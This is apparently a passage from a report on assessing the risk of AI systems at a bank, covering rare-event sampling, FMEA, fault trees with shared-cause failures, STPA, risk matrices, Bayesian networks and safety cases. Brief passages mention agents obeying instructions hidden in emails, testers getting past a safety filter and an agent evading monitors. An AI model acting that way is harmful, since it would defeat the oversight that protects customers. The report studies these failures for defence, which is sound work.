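Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in five. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful. If each of those replies is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, each counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate for the original model is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Without the alteration, 500 samples would probably contain no harmful replies. In experiments on small open models, the method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

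The altered model has to produce every important kind of failure that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that otherwise the estimates can become extremely unstable or collapse. If half the original model's failures are of a kind that the altered model almost never produces, 500 samples may contain none of them. The estimate would then be half the true rate, and nothing would indicate the error.

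*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare failures without altering the model. The method starts many replies, uses the model's internal activations to judge which unfinished replies are closest to failure, and devotes more of the sampling to those. This breaks a rare event into more common steps. If a failure requires three steps, each with a 2% chance once the previous one has happened, its overall probability is eight in a million, but a few hundred samples per step give a rough estimate. How much this reduces the sampling needed depends on how well the activations indicate an approaching failure.

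A bank that rents a closed model usually can't apply either method itself, because both need access to the model's internals. An estimate for one query is also of little use for predicting others. Angell and colleagues found that a benign rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

All these methods also need an accurate checker. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the checker wrongly flags one in 10,000 acceptable replies, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure, and the measured rate will be roughly 11 times the true rate. Employees can correct this by reviewing the flagged replies, but that won't reveal failures the checker missed or was never designed to look for.

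## Which established risk assessment methods still work, and for which systems?

A test can measure only the failures somebody decided to look for. Safety engineers have other methods for deciding what to look for, working out how failures combine and choosing safeguards. Most of these methods are older than modern AI, and each depends on an assumption about the system. If a bank uses a credit model, a letter-writing model and an agent, the credit model may meet a method's assumption even if the other two don't.

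### Statistical validation and backtesting

To validate a credit model, a bank compares the model's forecasts with the outcomes of loans not used to train it. After launch, the bank repeats the comparison regularly and investigates any gap too large to attribute to chance. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers an 8% risk of default, the bank should expect 80 defaults, with a standard error of about nine. Chance could plausibly explain 95 defaults, but 120 would call for an investigation. This calculation treats the defaults as independent, so the bank has to allow for recessions separately.

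The method needs many known outcomes, and new cases that resemble the old ones. A credit model meets these conditions until a distribution shift occurs. For letters, people have to grade a sample, and an average grade can hide the most serious errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital administration, describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes. The median note needed changes to only 9% of its text, but 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. With a sample this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A bank should likewise sort errors in its letters by severity and estimate a rate for each class.

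For an agent, each case is a whole run, including the final state of the customer's account. The bank can use this method for failures that happen once in 50 tasks, but not for those too rare to appear in a feasible number of test runs.

### The model inventory and periodic review

Banks keep an inventory of their models that records each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, users and importance, and whether it has passed validation. Staff review the models on a schedule. This method works if a model stays the same between reviews. Narayanan and Nagaraj consider it reasonably adequate for credit scorecards, because the bank knows a scorecard's inputs, calculations and outputs when it registers the scorecard.

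Each supplier update to a rented language model has to trigger a new review. An agent can change in more ways; for example, somebody can alter its purpose by editing the prompt, without anyone recording a change to the model. A standard inventory also doesn't distinguish an agent that can only read balances from an equally accurate one that can move money. It doesn't include a procedure for suspending a payment agent when the agent that reads messages for it fails validation, either.

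Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a live inventory instead. Software scans the agents' configuration files, registers each agent's model version, prompt, tools and declared dependencies, and prevents an agent from running until it has passed its tests. If an agent fails a test, the software immediately suspends every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents that depended on the failed one and left the other ten running. The rule therefore works when the map of dependencies is complete, but it misses any dependency that nobody has declared, such as two agents reading the same file of notes.

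### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and many industries now use it. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The team lists the functions of the system and its parts.
2. For each function, they list the failure modes, which are the ways it could fail.
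3. They identify the causes of each failure mode and its effects on the part and on the whole system.
4. They score its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
5. They choose remedies for the risks they have identified.

The risk priority number has the same weakness as "probability times consequence". If wrong fees in letters score 2 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 5 for detection, and payments to the wrong person score 8, 2 and 5, both get 80 even though the wrong payments are more severe.

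FMEA assumes that a team can list the ways each part may fail and judge how often each failure will happen. For a credit model they usually can, because its failures include missing fields, incomes in the wrong currency and outdated training data. For generated text, they can list kinds of error but not every specific error. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes an FMEA done before researchers tested a model that writes heart-scan reports for patients. The researchers listed invented clinical implications, omitted changes over time and misread numbers as failure modes. In the test, the model wrote one report that wrongly said the patient had been treated with a pacemaker. The researchers had foreseen this kind of error but couldn't tell from the analysis which report would contain it, so they concluded that people must still check the reports.

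Likelihood scores are also harder to estimate for a language model than for a person. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that summarises market trends flawlessly but can't reliably read graphs. A manager can often infer a clerk's weaknesses from the clerk's strengths, but the same inference may be wrong for a model.

For agents, much of the list can come from past faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 agent systems and sorted a sample of 385 into 34 types. Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI with a table of 12 failure modes, including stale or poisoned memory, changes to a tool's interface and facts lost when one agent summarises for another. They give causes, warning signs and controls for each mode but drop the likelihood score, which is sensible because the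 table is useful for choosing safeguards even when nobody knows how often the failures occur.

Even a careful list of failure modes can be incomplete. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied an automated radiotherapy planner that experts had already analysed. Specialists used four language models to suggest further failure modes and found 79 that the earlier analyses had missed. They may not all be important. But a general-purpose agent has a much broader task than the planner, so a list of its failure modes is likely to have larger gaps.

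### Fault trees and event trees

FMEA mostly considers failures one at a time, but many accidents require several failures together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of such combinations in nuclear plants. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

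A fault tree works backwards from an accident, the "top event", to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. If the failures are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, they multiply the probabilities that each failure does not happen and subtract the result from one. They also look for minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are just enough to cause the top event. If a minimal cut set contains only one failure, the system has no safeguard to prevent that failure from causing the accident.

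An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its branches, each conditional on what has already happened on that path.

Both methods need components with known, stable failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, but can't usefully divide a neural network this way. A bank can avoid this problem by treating the whole model as one component. It can measure a credit model's error rate and combine it with that of the loan officer who reviews referrals. A letter-writing model's error rate depends on what customers ask, so the bank needs a separate rate for each type of letter and has to measure the rates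 again after an update.

An agent is harder to fit into a tree because it can take a "non-predefined and indefinite set of actions" (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, 2025). Nobody can draw a branch for every route the agent might take through a task. A bank can still draw a tree for one accident, such as a change to the wrong card that gets past an automatic checker, and the fixed safeguards against it.

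### A worked fault tree

Suppose the bank's agent chooses the wrong card in 5% of tasks, and the checker that reviews each change misses 5% of the wrong ones. The top event is a wrong change that reaches the account. It requires both failures, so the tree has one AND gate. If the failures are independent, the probability is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%, which is one task in 400.

Now suppose that 40% of each system's failures have a cause that affects both. For example, both may misread the same ambiguous phrase in the customer's message. The tree then needs an OR gate at the top, because the accident can happen through the shared cause alone or through two separate failures. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. The calculation has three steps:

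shared cause: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02

separate failure of each system, if the shared cause is absent: (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02) = 0.0306

both fail: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209

The result is about 2.1%, or one task in 48. This is more than eight times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, a cut set with only one event.

The table shows how the result depends on the shared fraction and what happens if the bank adds another checker with the same 5% failure rate and the same shared cause.

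| Share of failures with a common cause | Agent and one checker | Agent and two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 40% | 2.09% | 2.00% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 4.75% |

The extra checker makes the accident 20 times rarer if the checkers fail independently, but it makes almost no difference if 40% of their failures have a shared cause, because that cause makes every checker fail at once. The bank would do better to remove the cause, for example by having the agent ask which card the customer means.

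An event tree can extend the calculation. If the bank sends the customer a message after each change, and 40% of customers overlook a mistake in it, an error goes unnoticed in 0.1% of tasks if failures are independent, but in about 0.8% with the shared cause. This assumes that customers overlook both kinds of mistake equally often.

### Why one language model makes failures dependent

An agent and a checker built on the same language model were trained on the same data, so they share many gaps and misconceptions. Giving the checker a different prompt does not change what the model learned.

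*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this effect in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another and fixed rules, not a model, scored the results. When both agents were instances of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. Both failed in about 36% of all missions, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. If the two failed equally often, these figures correspond to a shared fraction of about 95% in the formula above. With that shared fraction and 5% failure rates, the checker would catch only about one in 20 of the agent's errors.

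The bank shouldn't simply adopt 95% as its own figure, because the missions were difficult for this model and some of the joint failures may come from the handoff rather than the shared training. But replacing one of the agents with a different model significantly reduced the dependence, so sharing a model was part of the cause. Whether the different models came from the same company made no significant difference.

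Different models can still fail together if they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points to causes outside the model, such as a corrupted search index, shared monitoring data or a common tool. Software engineers found a similar problem when separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs often failed on the same inputs because the teams worked from the same specification and some inputs were difficult for everyone.

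### A fault tree tested on real models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to a system that reads official hazard statements for chemicals. Three models read the same web page, and the system kept each statement that a majority reported. The researchers ran the system ten times on each of nine substances. All the failures involved the seven substances with more than one hazard statement.

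| Reader | Failures on the seven substances |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 |

Voting protected the system against its weakest model but did no better than the best model alone. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a redundant system with its best member, not with the average. They also treated the voting software as a component that can fail. If it failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model, however many models took part.

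The vote's estimated failure rate was 3.6% to 6.2% when calculated from the three models' separate results, and 1.2% to 5.0% when based on the votes themselves. The ranges overlap, which is encouraging, but nine substances are too few to establish how accurate the calculation is. Repeating each substance ten times adds little information, because each model tended to fail on the same substances each time.

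The single failed vote happened in a way that the calculation didn't cover, because the tree had no branch for it. A server error removed Gemini's answer, and the system's rule for a missing answer then required the two remaining models to agree, but one of them left out a statement.

### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for such routes by imagining how each part of a process could depart from its design. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1960s. The team states what a step should do and then applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. For each plausible deviation, the team discusses causes, consequences and safeguards.

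For the step "move the payment date back by up to 14 days", the guide word "no" could mean that the agent tells the customer the date has moved when it hasn't. "More" could mean a delay of 40 days, "reverse" an earlier date, and "other than" a change to a different card. The team can use the guide words without knowing how the model works, but it needs a clear statement of what the step should do.

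A credit model meets this requirement because its inputs and outputs have fixed meanings. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes two earlier projects that adapted HAZOP to assess AI systems and derive safety requirements from the results. A team can apply the guide words to a letter's required contents, such as the fee, the refund date and any promise the bank makes, although the letter as a whole has no single correct form to deviate from.

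HAZOP works well for an agent's tool calls, because each has defined inputs and a defined effect, but not for the agent's route through a task, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. HAZOP also works poorly when someone is trying to defeat the system, which is partly why Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using it in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*.

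### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can also happen when no part has failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current and a technician who follows it. Each does roughly what its designers or managers intended, but the result is wrong. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and others developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats such accidents as a loss of control rather than as broken parts. It has four steps:

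1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives orders to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each order, or control action, they work out when it would be unsafe.
4. They look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action, and write constraints to prevent them.

In the third step, the analysts check a standard set of possibilities. The table shows them for the bank's agent and the action "move the payment date".

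| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it when it should | It removes the fee but leaves the old payment date |
| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | It changes the date on the wrong card |
| The timing is wrong | It changes the date after the payment has failed |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | It keeps retrying and moves the date three times |

The agent might repeat the change because the account software is slow to confirm the first one. The bank could then require the agent to read the date again before it retries. The bank can do this without estimating how often the software is slow or deciding whether the agent or the software is at fault.

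STPA assumes that the analysts know the control structure. A credit model's control structure is simple, and the analysis mainly covers the lending rule and the people who can override it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives guidelines for applying STPA to machine learning, including to harms beyond injury and property damage. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that hazard analysis needs only minor changes for machine learning systems.

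*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out safety analyses. The hazards it found included an unlogged call to the model, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and governing principles that changed between runs. Checking the model's text for false statements would not reveal any of these. STPA doesn't show how often the text is false, so a bank also needs statistical validation.

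### STPA applied to a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues used public documents from AI developers to apply STPA to a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. One unsafe action they identified was ordering the agent to stop only after it had done damage. The order might be late because the people in charge make the right decision but lose time getting approval, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also describes timing as a particular difficulty, because an AI system may act much faster than the people who control it.

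The researchers combined STPA with two related methods. The first checks whether a published safety plan assigns every control to somebody. Using it, they found that the developers' public documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it, though the companies may have such a person without saying so. The second looks for ways in which normal work gradually weakens safeguards. Its results suggested, for example, that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation rather than examine the code. The researchers also used it to identify a sudden risk, which arises when a company upgrades the agent but keeps the old model's monitoring.

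Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm these plausible hazards, and they deliberately didn't rank them by likelihood or severity. They also note that other analysts might draw a different control structure and find different hazards. The analysis of normal work assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it doesn't cover an agent that tries to evade its monitors.

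STPA also takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items to analyse can grow exponentially, and proposes using language models to help. Carlucci and colleagues used them to suggest scenarios, but caution that this can influence which scenarios analysts consider. A bank that gives its agent a new tool has to repeat at least part of the analysis, because the tool adds control actions.

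### Risk matrices

Many organisations decide which hazards to deal with first by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Assessors place each hazard in a cell, which determines its priority. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

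A risk matrix can be useful only if assessors know roughly how likely each hazard is. They can estimate this from past loans for a credit model, and from a marked sample for common errors in letters. For an agent's rare failures, the evidence may fit almost any cell, and the assessors' choice then mostly reflects their opinion. For example, 100 test runs without a harmful transfer are consistent with a rate of one in 100 or one in a million.

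An assumption about dependence can also change which cell of the matrix a risk falls in. Suppose a matrix has one likelihood band from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and another from one in 100 to one in ten. The accident in the worked fault tree falls in the lower band if the failures are independent, and in the higher one if 40% have a shared cause. The bank could mark every cell that the evidence allows instead of just one, which would show where it needs more information.

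Touzet and colleagues warn against another shortcut, using a model's score on a capability test as a measure of risk. The score may inform the risk estimate, but the bank also needs to know how people will use the model, what harm could follow and which safeguards would prevent it.

### Must failures be known in advance?

The main objection to using these methods for AI is that nobody can list the failures beforehand. Jackson and colleagues argue that probabilistic risk assessment works for nuclear plants because engineers can broadly specify how the parts may fail. But language models work in open-ended settings, their errors are hidden in plausible text, and people can't easily inspect how they reach their answers. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They and others are adapting probabilistic risk assessment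 to handle these problems.

Published failures give the objection some support. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined a collection of failed agent runs called Who&When. In 45% of the failures in the collection's hand-crafted part, a provider's content filter had crashed the run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The usual ways of classifying failures, by symptom or by the agent responsible, had no category for this. Now that researchers have described it, a team can add it to an FMEA or a fault tree. So the objection is strongest for a new kind of agent and weakens as experience grows, provided the agent doesn't change faster than the list of known failures.

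A common reply is that a bank can prevent a loss without knowing everything that might cause it. An agent might send money to a stranger because it misread a name, followed instructions hidden in an email or made an error that nobody has seen before. The account software can guard against all three by refusing every transfer to a new recipient until the customer confirms it. STPA leads analysts to such safeguards because it starts with losses and control actions rather than with broken parts. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists other strategies that don't depend on probabilities, such as dividing a system into compartments to contain damage and designing it to fail safely.

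The same study of failed runs supports this approach. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. So in about 63% of all failed runs, useful feedback was available but had no effect. Analysts could look for this weakness in a control structure without knowing what the original error would be. But some of the evidence may have been clear only in hindsight, so better controls might not have prevented all of these failures.

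STPA requires less foresight than a fault tree, but analysts still have to know which losses matter and what the agent can do. They can examine every tool if the bank's agent has only five, each with fixed limits. But if the agent can also run its own code or use a web browser, it may find a way to move money that isn't in their diagram, and the confirmation rule may not apply to it. Limiting an agent's tools therefore makes the risk assessment more complete, as well as limiting the damage the agent can do.

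### Which method suits which system

| Method | Predictive model | Generative model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical validation and backtesting | Holds | Holds if people mark a sample of outputs by severity | Holds for common failures if each whole run counts as one case; fails for rare ones because there are too few runs |
| Inventory with periodic review | Holds | Holds if every supplier update triggers a review | Holds only if a live inventory replaces periodic review |
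| FMEA | Holds | Holds if the team lists kinds of error instead of faulty parts | Holds for tools, memory and permissions; fails for the agent's plans because nobody can list them all |
| Fault and event trees | Holds if the model counts as one component | Holds with a separate error rate for each type of request and an allowance for shared causes | Holds for a fixed safeguard, with an allowance for shared causes; fails for whole tasks because the possible routes are too many to list |
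| HAZOP | Holds | Holds if the team applies it to the required contents of the text | Holds for single tool calls; fails for whole tasks because the steps are not fixed |
| STPA | Holds | Holds if the analysis covers the people and software around the model | Holds if analysts repeat it whenever tools or permissions change |
| Risk matrix | Holds | Holds for errors common enough to measure | Fails for rare, severe failures because the evidence fits several likelihood bands |

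## How can risk be estimated when there is little failure data?

If a bank's AI agent has never sent money to a stranger, the bank has no failure rate to put into a fault tree or a risk matrix. The bank can't wait for enough failures to measure the rate, because each one could cost a customer their savings. Assessors therefore combine the little data they have with expert judgement, and try to show how uncertain the resulting estimate is.

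### Ranges in place of single probabilities

The simplest method is to state a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance of inaccurate output at 25% to 50% instead of 40%. The evaluator considers an error at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than heads in one toss. The range describes what the evaluator knows, not how much the error rate varies.

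They also recommend rating the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. Two analysts might both estimate 1% to 5%, one after marking 2,000 test runs and the other after an afternoon's discussion, and a manager should treat the two estimates differently. Even careful analysis of scarce data produces weak knowledge, so a weak rating is a sign that more data may be worth collecting, not that the analyst did poor work.

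Few evaluators report uncertainty this fully. Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on the fairness of hiring software and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. In 75% of cases, researchers reported results with no estimate of variability.

### Which range to narrow

Suppose the bank's agent performs a million tasks a year. The bank believes that the agent attempts a harmful, irreversible action in somewhere between one in a million and one in 10,000 tasks. A checker reviews each action before it takes effect and misses between 10% and 50% of the harmful ones. The expected number of harmful events a year is the number of tasks times the two probabilities:

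lowest: 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.1

highest: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 50

The bank should therefore expect anything from one event in ten years to about one a week. The table shows how much the bank would gain by learning either probability exactly.

| What the bank learns | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.1 to 50 |
| The checker misses 20% | 0.2 to 20 |
| The agent attempts a harmful action in one task in 100,000 | 1 to 5 |

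Narrowing the estimate of the attempt rate would help more than narrowing that of the miss rate, because the attempt rate is uncertain by a factor of 100 and the miss rate by only a factor of five. The attempt rate also matters more to the decision. If the bank will tolerate one event a year, an attempt rate below two in a million is acceptable even if the checker misses half the attempts, while a rate above one in 100,000 is unacceptable even if it misses only 10%. The miss rate affects the decision only if the attempt rate lies between those two values.

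The attempt rate is also harder to measure. By the rule of three, the bank needs about 300,000 runs without a harmful attempt to bring the upper end of its estimate down to one in 100,000. To measure the miss rate, it could plant 200 harmful actions and count how many get past the checker. If 40 do, the miss rate is probably between 14% and 26%, but that still leaves a range of 0.14 to 26 events a year. The planted actions may also be easier to spot than real ones. A full year of use without an event would lower the top of the range from 50 to about three, but the bank would be exposed to the risk during that year.

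### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

A range is useful only for a failure that somebody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore begin their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment with a structured search for hazards:

1. Assessors go through a list of the system's aspects. These are its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the areas of life in which it could do harm.
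2. They suppose that one aspect reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from a system that does something too well as well as harm from one that fails.
3. They trace the path from that aspect to the harm, working both forwards and backwards, and estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it.
4. They place the harm in one of six severity levels and its probability in one of nine likelihood levels. The likelihood levels run from at least one in ten to less than one in a trillion.
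5. A fixed table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects, and a log records the evidence and assumptions.

In one of their examples, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, and the assessor uses this figure as partial evidence for one step of a path to misuse. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that a criminal will target its agent this year, and a 10% chance that the payment software will fail to stop a bad transfer. Multiplying these by the 30% gives 0.3%. But a criminal who makes five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the filter at least once, which raises the result to 0.8%. Both results fall between one in 1,000 and one in 100, so an assessor who records only that band doesn't have to know how many times the criminal will try.

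When a team's estimates differ widely, members compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. This guards against underestimating a single scenario, but reporting the highest level can hide the combined risk of many scenarios. For example, if 100 independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is about 10%. The tool also counts the scenarios at each level, so a reader could notice this.

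When Wisakanto and colleagues described the tool, it was an early spreadsheet in its first user testing. They acknowledge that the method takes a lot of expert time and that another team might not reach exactly the same levels.

### Scenario models and expert judgement

A more numerical approach starts from what AI models can do in tests. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to criminals and states that use AI for hacking:

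1. They chose nine representative kinds of attack and divided each into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
2. They estimated the yearly damage from each kind of attack if attackers made little or no use of AI. This is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.
3. They chose two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of AI ability.
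4. Experts estimated how each of the four factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
5. A computer drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a distribution of yearly damage instead of a single figure.

Small increases in several factors can combine into a large increase in damage. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, and raises the success rate to 3%, the annual damage more than doubles to $21.6 million.

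In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. The estimates rose significantly further for an AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the nine models.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack in two rounds, with a discussion in between (a Delphi study). They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. To extend the study, the researchers also had language models act as experts. The models gave similar probabilities to the human experts but often lower quantities, so their estimates of total risk were lower. Their estimates were also less uncertain, particularly for more capable AI, but this is weak evidence of greater knowledge because language models tend to share errors.

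Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts where one of the main disputes was how to elicit expert estimates of risk. Few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is changing it. Some participants suggested using skilled general forecasters, but others doubted that their skill would carry over to such technical questions. Experts simulated by AI are inexpensive, but using them is partly circular because the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. Participants broadly agreed that benchmarks should be tailored to particular risk scenarios.

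Monte Carlo simulation can add an easily overlooked assumption about how plausible each value within a range is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fits a probability distribution to each expert's estimates. In the bank's example, the distribution would cover the range of attempt rates. If every rate between one in a million and one in 10,000 is equally plausible, and the checker misses 30% on average, the bank should expect about 15 events a year. If every order of magnitude is equally plausible, it should expect about six. The bank has no data that favour either assumption.

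### Bayesian networks

The worked example also treated the attempt rate and the miss rate as unrelated. A Bayesian network can represent a link between them. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values.

Suppose the agent and its checker use the same language model, and there is a 10% chance that the supplier's latest update has weakened it. If it has, both rates are at the top of their ranges, and the bank should expect 50 events a year. If it hasn't, both are at the bottom, and the bank should expect 0.1. The overall expectation is

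0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 5.1 events a year

Multiplying the average attempt rate by the average miss rate, as if they were unrelated, would give only 1.5.

The bank can also use Bayes' theorem to update the network with new evidence. If it runs 10,000 tests, it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful attempt if the update weakened the model, and a 1% chance if it did not. If the bank sees such an attempt, the probability that the update weakened the model rises from 10% to 88%, and the expected number of events rises to 44 a year. If it sees none, the probability falls to 4% and the expected number of events falls to 2.1 a year.

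Murray and colleagues built their nine attack models as Bayesian networks because the later steps of an attack depend on the earlier ones. Jackson and colleagues describe another network that would estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set limit, so that a government or company could act on it. Such networks quickly become hard to fill in, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

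The workshop reached no agreement on which structure suits which risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every link between inputs takes a lot of work, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Many participants doubted that the available data justified very detailed models. Building several simple models and comparing them had more support. If two models give different estimates of the damage but rank the same safeguard first, the bank has some reason to install that safeguard.

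### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The bank might claim that its agent can't send a customer's money to a stranger. That claim could rest on three others: the payment software blocks payments to new recipients until the customer confirms them, the agent can't give that confirmation itself, and the agent has no other way to move money. The bank would need evidence for each, such as test results or a review of the agent's permissions.

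The argument holds only if all three claims are true. If the bank is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, it can be only 86% sure of the conclusion. However the claims are related, it can be at least 85% sure. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument, and that assessors may define the setting too narrowly because this makes the case easier to argue. The bank's case, for example, doesn't cover an agent that gives a stranger the customer's password. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases as a complement to risk models, which can supply some of the evidence for a safety case.

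Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, express a safety case as numerical limits and test them on a simulated customer service agent at a bank. One limit allows an irreversible catastrophe, such as a large transfer that can't be recalled, in at most one session in 1,000. Human review could reduce the rate to about 0.66 in 1,000, which is within the limit but would still mean about 660 catastrophes a year if the agent handled a million sessions. They conclude that the bank should make such actions technically impossible instead of setting a tolerable rate for them. Their figures are illustrative and were not measured on a real agent.

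### Measures of the worst losses

Banks have long used measures that focus on rare, large losses. Value at risk at 99% is the loss a bank will exceed in only 1% of cases. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in that worst 1%. Suppose an agent loses $80,000 in one task in 200 and nothing in the rest. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because 99.5% of tasks cost nothing. Its expected shortfall is $40,000, because half of the worst 1% of tasks cost $80,000 and the other half cost nothing.

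Nagaraj and Lee found a similar gap in their simulation of 500,000 sessions. Without safeguards, the value at risk was about $17,000 and the expected shortfall about $166,000. Review and better ways to reverse actions brought the value at risk below the bank's limit of $2,500, so a bank that used only this measure would have approved the agent. However, the expected shortfall stayed above $2,500 because some transfers remained irreversible.

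One method estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach, much as banks calculate expected losses on loans. But an attack can worsen all three at once, so multiplying their averages can underestimate the harm. In one simulation, an attack raised the chance of a harmful action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, made harm harder to reverse and extended its reach. The average loss per session was $1,775, about twice the $838 obtained by multiplying the three averages. Only 3% of sessions were attacked, but they made up 98% of the 1% of sessions with the largest losses.

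Some researchers use FAIR, a cybersecurity method that estimates yearly financial losses based on how often threats occur, how likely they are to succeed and how much they would cost. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) draws on FAIR to model risks to data protection, fairness, accuracy, robustness and information security together.

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, links tail losses to what an agent believes. In the example, a language model reads market data and gives probabilities for four conditions, from "risk-on" (investors are confident) to "crisis". A Bayesian calculation blends these with the previous day's beliefs, and the result determines how much to invest. The risk score is

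Belief-at-Risk = entropy × (1 + drift) × expected shortfall

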